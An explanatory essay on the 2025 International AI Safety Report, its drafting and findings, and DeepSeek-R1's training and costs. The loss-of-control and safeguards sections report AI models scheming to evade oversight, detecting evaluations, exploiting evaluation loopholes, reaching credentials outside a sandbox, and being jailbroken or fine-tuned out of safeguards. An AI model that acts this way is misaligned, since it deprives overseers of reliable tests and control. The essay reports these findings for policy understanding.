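# The first International AI Safety Report and DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

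## How the report was commissioned and written, November 2023 to December 2024

On 29 January 2025 the British government published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) by Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts. It surveys the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how developers might reduce those risks. Two days before it came out, technology shares fell sharply over R1, a cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. The experts had stopped considering new evidence on 5 December 2024, more than a year after governments asked for the report.

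### The mandate from Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They resolved to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks from "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable models of the day, and to keep it current as capabilities grew.

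The countries committed to a report in a short text of 2 November, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023); the longer declaration does not mention one. They agreed to support an independent review of existing research, which would identify priorities for further work and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The rule against recommendations, the best-known restriction on the report, was therefore in place from the start.

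The idea came from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who had proposed a global expert panel the week before. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) traced it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. He also said that every country present had promised to nominate experts, and he defended his decision to invite China.

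As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work and promised to provide a secretariat. The only reasons for the choice in the official statement are his Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The seat may have mattered as much as the award, since the UK wanted the report to inform the UN's own advisory body on AI, and Sunak emphasized the Secretary-General's support.

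### How far the comparison with the IPCC holds

Bengio repeated the comparison with the IPCC on his website, and the UK government put it near the top of its press release on publication day, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The comparison is partly fair. Like the IPCC, Bengio's group assessed published research instead of doing its own, and it worked with experts nominated by governments. When the government announced the guiding principles in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, it credited the IPCC, among others, as a model.

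The report differs from IPCC reports in who controls the text. The IPCC has several levels of endorsement (IPCC, 2024). Member governments approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, in session with the scientists who drafted it. They only "accept" the long underlying chapters, which means they agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through the wording.

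Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair had the final decision on the AI report's scope, writing group membership and content, down to the wording. No government could overrule the Chair, even on the executive summary. Governments' nominees sat on an Expert Advisory Panel that was to meet at least twice and comment on drafts. The Chair and secretariat were to seek consensus among the panel members. If that failed, the Chair decided, and a member who still disagreed could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

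Under this arrangement, governments had not agreed to the AI report's findings, including any they disliked, so Bengio could not tell the leaders in Paris that their governments had approved it. The IPCC's chair could say this about its reports. *Governmental Approval*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on the IPCC, quotes its former chair Rajendra Pachauri telling a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". However, the chapter also warns that government involvement can sometimes make the IPCC's reports less relevant to policy.

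Bengio gained independence and, probably, speed. His group produced a first version in about six months. In January 2025, after the writing was finished, he could still add his own note on the newest models. Thirty governments would probably not have agreed on every line of it in the time available.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank and one of the report's outside reviewers, argued for two processes. The UN would run a broad, IPCC-style assessment over several years, with member states deeply involved to give it legitimacy. A separate international body would continue to produce yearly reports on the risks of advanced AI. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, with Bengio as a co-chair.

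### From the Interim Report to publication

The UK named the advisory panel on 1 February 2024. It initially had 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The countries were the 28 that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, plus Mexico and New Zealand. A nominee from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, joined later.

The preliminary version, known as the Interim Report, was the work of 75 experts and appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. In a closing note to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that the short time had left many important issues untouched or only briefly covered. He had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, and had taken comments from only a handful of civil society organisations, all of them British. He acknowledged that excluding companies had a drawback, since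 they drive most of the advances in AI and do much of the research on its risks. He therefore invited both companies and civil society to send in evidence for the full report.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, used the right to record dissent. He found the report's tone excessively negative and thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might lead policymakers to take less notice. He also asked for more on the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. The appendix contains no other objections, including from China or the United States. This is weak evidence of agreement, because nominees could also get passages changed by commenting on drafts, and no public record shows how often this happened.

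Over the following months, scientists, companies, civil society groups and policymakers sent in comments. The experts covered a wider range of literature and added topics, the largest being open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. The Interim Report had explicitly not covered these in detail. The experts also reorganized the text for policymakers, so that sections described gaps in the evidence and the difficulties policymakers face in making decisions. The writing team, including the lead writer, grew from 16 people to 29.

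The report was published slightly later than planned. Under the procedures, the second version was due in the last quarter of 2024, and in May the UK government still expected it by the end of the year. The experts considered evidence published before 5 December 2024, and the report came out eight weeks after that date, ahead of the Paris summit in February. During those eight weeks, a short lag for most scientific surveys, OpenAI announced o3 and DeepSeek released R1. Only Bengio's added note covers either model.

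### Who did what, and why there are two totals

The 96 people are Bengio as Chair, scientific lead Sören Mindermann of Mila (the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded), lead writer Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, 28 other members of the writing group, 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of the advisory panel. The citation at the back of the report lists the same 96 names.

The Chair appointed the writers, who came mostly from universities and research institutes. He also appointed senior advisers to give direction, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The panel included people from government, research and industry. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

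The number 100 comes from the UK government, which used it without explanation in its press release and on the official download page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). It is most likely 96 rounded up, since adding the ten named members of the secretariat would give 106. The British and French ministers wrote "over 90" in their joint foreword.

A more misleading mistake is the claim that thirty countries and three international organisations nominated all the experts. They nominated only the 33 panel members, about a third of the total. The claim appears in the press release, which counts 100 experts, and in much the same form in Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), which counts 96.

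The outside reviewers, who are not counted among the 96, this time included 19 civil society and research organisations and 14 companies. The companies listed include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI or DeepSeek.

The secretariat was based in the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and had two more staff at Mila. It handled recruitment, gathered the panel's comments, coordinated the resulting edits and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. This work presumably gave British officials a closer view of the drafts than any other government had, but it did not amount to control over the report.

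The UK government also states on the download page that there was no industry or government influence over the content. Taken literally, that is too strong, because companies reviewed the text and several serving officials on the panel commented on it. It seems more accurate to say that the companies and officials could give advice, which Bengio and the writers could ignore.

### The rules and the scope

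The experts had full discretion over what they wrote. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any other single contributor or any government behind it, although Bengio, as Chair, bears ultimate responsibility for it. The contributors openly disagree on several major questions, and the text is supposed to set out their competing positions rather than a compromise between them.

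AI research moves too fast for the experts to rely on peer-reviewed papers alone, so they used looser tests of quality, such as whether a source describes its methods clearly and deals with objections in good faith. In the reference list, an asterisk marks work from AI companies, including preprints with at least half their authors at those companies, so readers can see how much of the evidence on a point comes from the industry.

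The reports mostly kept to the rule against recommending policies. The Interim Report ended by arguing that the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to broker consensus and to spend resources on the risks. The full report no longer appeals to that principle, but it still refers to "an urgent need to work towards international agreement", which is advice, though mild enough that few governments would object.

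The report does not assess the benefits of AI, though the authors call them vast and remind policymakers to weigh them. It also leaves out "narrow" AI, meaning systems for one task or a few similar ones, such as software that ranks search results. The Bletchley Declaration had counted some dangerous narrow systems as frontier AI. The experts chose to concentrate on general-purpose AI because it was advancing fastest and its risks were less well understood, and in the Interim Report they also cited a lack of time. The report excludes autonomous weapons as well, because other international forums deal with them.

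### The technical terms

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It does not have to handle both text and pictures, or match human abilities in all areas, as "artificial general intelligence" usually means. Even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, counts as general-purpose because it can do many different things within its field.

A model is the computer program at the core of an AI product. GPT-4 is a model, while the ChatGPT app is a system, which combines a model with an interface, content filters and other tools. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, mathematical structures made of many connected nodes. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and they largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without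 its developer.

Training sets the model's weights. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the model might receive the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and have to predict the 501st. Its guesses start out random, but an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes, and the predictions improve over an enormous number of examples. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets, often with feedback from thousands of contracted workers, to make it more useful.

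Compute is shorthand for computing resources, and also for the amount of calculation they perform. Researchers measure that amount in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Notable models of 2010 took about 10^15 operations to train on average. Inflection-2, a large model of 2023, took about 10^25, ten billion times as many.

Inference means running a finished model to produce an answer. Developers pay most of the cost of training in advance, whereas each question adds to the cost of inference.

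OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, on the way to its answer. It scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for the company's earlier GPT-4o, but it needed much more time and compute, both in training and in use. Letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem to get better answers is called inference scaling. Both o3 and R1 depend on it, and the experts had only a few months of evidence on it when they stopped writing.

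## What the report found

The report covers capabilities, risks and risk management, in that order. Nearly two years later, AI has changed enough that some of the report's findings can be tested.

### Growth in capabilities

In 2019 the leading language model, GPT-2, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or count to ten. Five years later the best models wrote short computer programs and scored highly on university entrance exams. The International AI Safety Report attributed most of this progress to scaling, or putting more resources into training. It estimated that the compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year and the amount of training data about 2.5-fold. Algorithms were also improving, so that each year a developer could reach a given level of performance with about a third of the compute needed the year before. Chips gained only about 30% a year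 in efficiency, so most of the extra compute came from companies buying more of them.

Multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency gives a twelvefold gain each year, but this probably counts some progress twice. The experts called the efficiency estimate the more uncertain one, and noted that some new methods help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Measuring only the large runs would credit the technique with a gain that partly depends on having more chips.

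AI models' test scores rose quickly. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 70% that September, matching people with a PhD in the subject of each question. People without such a PhD could not answer the questions correctly even with internet access.

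Models with high test scores were still unreliable. When researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to simple school maths problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 17.5%. Some models' training data also included the answers to test questions, which inflated their scores.

### Inference scaling and its cost

The jump to 70% came partly from o1-preview's long chain of thought. Developers can also have a model answer the same question many times and choose among the answers. Two studies of such methods found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for inference.

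Each equal gain in capability therefore requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute raises a test score by ten points, the next ten points take 100 times the original compute, and the ten after that take 1,000 times. An answer that cost one cent at the start would cost ten dollars after a gain of 30 points.

Training shows a similar pattern, but a developer can spread the cost of training, unlike the cost of inference, over all its users. Inference scaling therefore makes the most sense where a better answer is very valuable, as in scientific research, and less sense in everyday chat.

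Inference scaling also complicates regulation, because a model's abilities can keep growing after its training ends. The experts cited a review of 16 ways to improve a model after pre-training, including fine-tuning and better use of inference. These methods generally took less than 1% of the pre-training compute, yet improved results about as much as five times more training resources would have. A regulator who tests a model on release day may therefore underestimate what users can do with it a year later.

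Falling prices partly offset the cost. GPT-3 cost about $25 per million words in 2022, and a year later an equally capable model cost about $1. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Each answer gets cheaper, but on a logarithmic curve each further gain still costs a multiple of the previous one.

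The early evidence for inference scaling has held up well. In the second edition of the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit inference scaling with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### How fast progress would be

The experts thought capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. They found support for all three and gave no probabilities.

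The disagreement was mostly about scaling. Sceptics argued that current models rely at least partly on memorised patterns and lack common sense, so further progress might need conceptual breakthroughs that could take many years. Others replied that scaling had already overcome many limitations of early models. Inference scaling and the growing use of AI in AI research could conceivably make progress even faster. Such a wide range of possible rates of progress is hard to prove wrong and gives governments little help in deciding which to plan for.

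The International AI Safety Report projected that, if the trend in training compute continued, developers would train some models with about 100 times the compute of 2023's largest models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. It used GPT-4 as the reference point for 2023. The report concluded that supplies of power, chips and data would probably allow this growth if companies kept investing.

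Public estimates from 2026 fall short of the projection. The largest known training run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends and had two staff members among the report's writers. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, which it considers similar. By that estimate, Grok 4 used roughly 30 times as much compute as GPT-4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. A company may have completed a larger run without disclosing it, so the projection could still be right.

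Hardware probably did not prevent larger training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, enough for a run 100 times GPT-4's size in about five months. He expected capacity to more than double by the end of 2026. But companies also need their chips to serve users and run experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch researcher calculates that a run of 10^27 operations, about 60 times GPT-4's compute, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The experts seem to have been right that such runs were feasible, but too ready to assume that companies would choose to do them.

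The report's view of AI agents, which plan and act on a computer with little human oversight, has become outdated faster. Most experts agreed that AI could not independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming. In one set of experiments, agents beat human engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours, but lost when both had eight. Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time. Two studies found that models did even worse than a constant error rate would predict.

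By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a looser standard, the length of task that a model completes half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work on that measure, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. AI can therefore now complete some projects that would take a person several days, though not reliably.

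### Three classes of risk

The report sorts risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use covers people deliberately causing harm, for example with fake intimate images, propaganda, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures, such as false medical advice, biased decisions and, at the extreme, loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include job losses, dependence on a few suppliers, energy use and threats to privacy and copyright.

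The evidence for these risks varied greatly. The experts considered scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations well established, though they lacked reliable figures on how common some of these were. They had some early data on jobs. Writers' monthly earnings on one online platform had fallen 5.2% four months after ChatGPT came out, but economists disagreed about whether such losses would spread or whether new work would offset them. For the most severe risks, the experts had to rely mainly on laboratory tests and theory.

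### Cyber offence

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report described the risk from AI-assisted hacking as growing but still limited. On a challenge set by DARPA, the US military's research agency, o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities in software without human help, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. Google's Big Sleep system helped discover an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the people who found it had it fixed.

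Such results are weaker evidence about real attacks than they might seem. Finding a flaw in code that one can read is easier than breaking into an unfamiliar network, where a single wrong character can ruin an attack. On another benchmark, unaided models solved no challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Scores can also be too high if the solutions were in a model's training data, or too low because a near miss counts as a failure even if a human hacker could easily finish the job.

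The experts did not know whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. They expected attackers to gain if AI automated attacks but not the defences against them, or if some defenders could not get the best tools. They worried especially about old software and about how long hospitals and power companies can take to install fixes.

Later evidence supports this worry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Bengio and colleagues also report more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations. So far this has not clearly produced a wave of attacks. In data that Stewart highlighted in October 2026, cyber incidents stayed flat after the release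 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Biological weapons

Earlier studies had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological attack. But expert evaluators preferred plans from OpenAI's o1 to those of people with a PhD 72% of the time, and o1's plans contained details that the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats, and raised the biological risk rating of its best model from "low" to "medium".

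This evidence concerns written plans, and a good plan does not provide the materials or laboratory skill needed to carry it out. State weapons programmes have failed at mass production and at spreading the agent. OpenAI did not test whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's guidance. o1's instructions also left out important safety information, which could endanger anyone following them. Outsiders could not easily settle these questions because governments keep much of the relevant research secret and treaties restrict some experiments.

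*Second Key Update*, a short report issued between the yearly editions, states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further in 2025 than OpenAI had with o1 by adding stronger safeguards to new models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The companies had not shown that the models could help someone build a biological weapon, but their tests could no longer rule it out.

### Loss of control

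The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This could happen passively, if people hand over decisions that are too fast or complex to supervise. Most research concerns active loss of control, in which a system hides what it is doing or resists being shut down.

An active loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control and does so. The experts agreed that current systems were not capable enough to undermine human control. Outside testers commissioned by OpenAI found that o1 had the basic abilities for simple "scheming" (pursuing a goal by evading oversight), but the experts considered such abilities rudimentary.

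Flawed feedback could cause a system to turn against its overseers. In one study, people had limited time to rate a model's summaries, and training on their ratings produced summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for picking up a coin that always appeared in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old location.

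Some researchers also argue mathematically that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually have a reason to escape oversight, because an overseer might interfere with almost any goal. But some of the main models behind this argument assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, which is false. It is also unclear what it means for today's systems to have goals. The argument is more useful for understanding how a loss of control could arise than for judging how likely it is.

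The experts disagreed sharply about whether people would lose control of AI in the next several years. Some considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. Much of the disagreement depended on the pace of progress. The experts could not rule out systems with the abilities needed for loss of control within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but otherwise thought such systems unlikely in that time.

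Their agreement about current systems is harder to confirm in late 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describes testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of this kind.

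Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the finished model as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the company's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Crossing such a boundary is far less serious than permanently escaping control. But it is no longer enough to say that current systems lack the ability to evade oversight, and the case for their safety now depends more on how they behave.

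### Why tests and safeguards fall short

Developers mostly assess risk through spot checks, trying a model in a limited set of situations. This works badly for a product that accepts almost any input. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and safety training can fail in languages that were rare in the training data. Red teams, which look for ways to make a model misbehave, find more problems than fixed tests do, but they cannot show that they have found them all. Users found ways around o1's safeguards within days of its release.

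Unlike engineers in other fields, AI developers largely cannot support their tests with an understanding of how their product works, because nobody can yet explain what most parts of a trained model do. The experts concluded that computer scientists could not guarantee that a system would never do a particular thing. Companies also sometimes gave outside evaluators only a few days with a new model and often limited their access.

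The report found that no safeguard could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and resist known tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. Training also tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them. In one experiment, further training on only ten harmful examples undid GPT-3.5's safeguards. The experts therefore favoured several layers of protection, such as safer training, filters and monitoring, so that one layer might catch what another missed.

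Safeguards have since improved, but not enough to overturn this finding. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards, has gradually become less successful. Attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Testing before release has also become less reliable, since a model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

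### The evidence dilemma

These weaknesses matter most when governments have to decide whether to act before a harm appears, a problem the experts called the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes advance suddenly, and risks can grow with them. Cheating with AI at schools and universities, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. Good evidence takes longer to gather, and some protections take years to build. Governments that wait for proof may act too late, but if they act on weak evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary.

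The experts described two kinds of scheme that might ease the dilemma. Under an early-warning scheme, a developer decides in advance which test results will trigger extra protections. One company, for instance, promised several layers of defence against misuse once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Developers can then delay the extra protections until there is some sign of danger, but the scheme fails if the tests miss the danger. Developers also usually set the thresholds themselves.

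The alternative is to make developers prove safety before release, as regulators do with aircraft and medical devices. The developer presents a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Lack of evidence then counts against release, so developers no longer benefit from not looking for dangers. But a safety case can leave out important dangers, and a regulator needs enough expertise to notice. Developers of powerful general-purpose models may also be unable to prove safety. Companies have adopted early warning faster, and by late 2025 at least 12 had published safety frameworks describing the tests and protections they planned, more than twice as many as a year before.

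A serious objection to the evidence dilemma is that governments can use it to justify either delay or haste. They can cite the danger of acting too early if they fear regulation, or of acting too late if they fear catastrophe. The dilemma does not establish how likely each mistake is, how much harm it would do or whether they could reverse it. The experts left those judgements to policymakers, as their mandate required.

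The objection is right that the dilemma cannot settle a policy, but it is still useful if governments apply it to one risk at a time. There is a good case for acting on weak evidence, as the three developers did with biological weapons in 2025, when the possible harm is irreversible and the precaution is cheap and easy to withdraw. The case is weaker for rules that are expensive or hard to repeal, and Bengio and colleagues now warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

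## DeepSeek-R1 and the report's analysis of cheap, open models

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, nine days before the International AI Safety Report came out. Anyone could download the weights under the MIT License, which lets people use, change and sell them with almost no conditions. Within days, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store.

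On Monday 27 January, investors sold technology shares, apparently worried that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lost nearly 17% of its market value. *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (Channels TV, 2025) puts the loss at $589 billion, and *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) rounds it to $600 billion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 3%, while the Dow Jones rose.

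The investors were alarmed partly by a training cost of about $6 million that DeepSeek had already published in December. The figure was for V3, the model on which R1 was built.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which greatly reduces computation. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The pre-trained model could already write plausible solutions to many problems, and DeepSeek then trained it to reason at length.

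*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. The team gave R1-Zero no worked solutions, only problems whose answers a computer could check.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. In maths, an attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the correct one and 0 if it did not. In coding, the program had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

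The algorithm then scored each attempt against the rest of its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, for example, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the reward for format. It then changed the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Comparing attempts with each other takes less computation than an older method, which requires a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward.

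R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer because it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It had learned to use inference scaling without any examples.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. They then collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on all of these.

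The last round of reinforcement learning included rewards based on other models' scores for helpfulness and safety. Guo and colleagues used these rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them can teach a model to exploit errors in the scoring. The same problem limits the whole method, which works well where a computer can check the answer. The researchers left out even mathematical proofs, which are hard to check.

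### Performance, price and training cost

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The scores are percentages, and the Codeforces score is the percentage of human competitors the model outperformed.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
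| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in competition maths and programming, the focus of its training, but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China and used OpenAI's published scores for it.

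The difference in price was much larger. At launch, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Lower costs may not explain the whole difference, however. The International AI Safety Report had noted that prices can also fall because companies accept smaller markups, and DeepSeek may have done so.

The training cost comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covers only the final training of V3. As the company stated, it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips.

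That figure also leaves out R1. In the revised version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, Guo and colleagues reported that the additional training took 147,000 GPU hours and cost $294,000. Together the two models cost about $5.9 million on this narrow definition, which again excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

### The Chair's note

Bengio devoted almost all of his note on recent developments to OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced in December but not released. It had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including a breakthrough that Bengio himself had thought out of reach until recently. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed its risks. But he noted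 that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on open-ended work, and that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

Bengio discussed R1 in one sentence, citing it as a sign that researchers were succeeding in lowering the cost of inference scaling. He named DeepSeek but did not mention that the company was Chinese or that anyone could download the model.

He had at most nine days to respond to R1, so a short mention is understandable, but the balance between o3 and R1 looks wrong in hindsight. OpenAI could still delay o3, restrict it or add safeguards, whereas DeepSeek had already given up control of R1's weights. Footnotes in passages on the pace of progress and the evidence dilemma refer readers to the note. The summaries that open the sections on open weights, market concentration and the research divide have no such footnote, although R1 matters to all three.

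### Costs, market concentration and the research divide

The experts regarded cost as a main reason so few companies and countries lead in AI. They cited an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, and a projection that the most expensive model would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They called such costs an insurmountable barrier for many companies, universities and states. Large companies can also spread the expense over more customers and use those customers' data to improve the next model. The experts therefore found the market still highly concentrated, and thought the gap in AI research between countries would probably widen.

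V3 seems to contradict this, since its final training cost about one thirty-fourth as much as Gemini Ultra's. Adding R1's reasoning cost less than $300,000, which some universities could afford, but a university would have needed a strong base model first. DeepSeek also had substantial resources. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. Companies use much of their computing for the experiments that make a cheap final run possible.

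R1 is also weak evidence against a widening research divide. The experts had described AI research as concentrated in a few Western countries and China, so another strong Chinese model fits their account. They were mainly concerned about poorer countries, where R1's effect was mixed. Researchers who could not afford to train a large model already depended on foreign open-weight ones, often under restrictive licences. They could now build on a much better model with few legal conditions. However, DeepSeek had optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and it might reason in English even when the question was in another language, a kind of weakness in foreign models that the experts had warned about.

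The International AI Safety Report was right about the cost of building the best models, which has continued to rise, but it gave too little weight to the cost of nearly matching them several months later. DeepSeek-R1 showed that this could be done cheaply, at least by a company with good engineers and plenty of chips.

### Was DeepSeek's model on trend?

The experts' figures implied that such models were coming. If compute per dollar grows as fast as chip efficiency, their estimates for algorithms and chips imply that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 a year, or nearly 8 (3.9^1.5) over 18 months. Another company could then match a $100 million model for about $26 million after one year and $13 million after 18 months.

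Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used similar reasoning in an essay published the same day as the International AI Safety Report. He guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, and he put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind American models. He therefore expected a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained for a few tens of millions of dollars, to cost three to four times less by then. V3 was also somewhat worse, which he counted as another factor of two in cost. A cost about eight times lower would thus be normal, and he thought V3 was "on-trend at best".

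Amodei was not a neutral judge, because DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and his main purpose was to defend American restrictions on chip exports to China. He also did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

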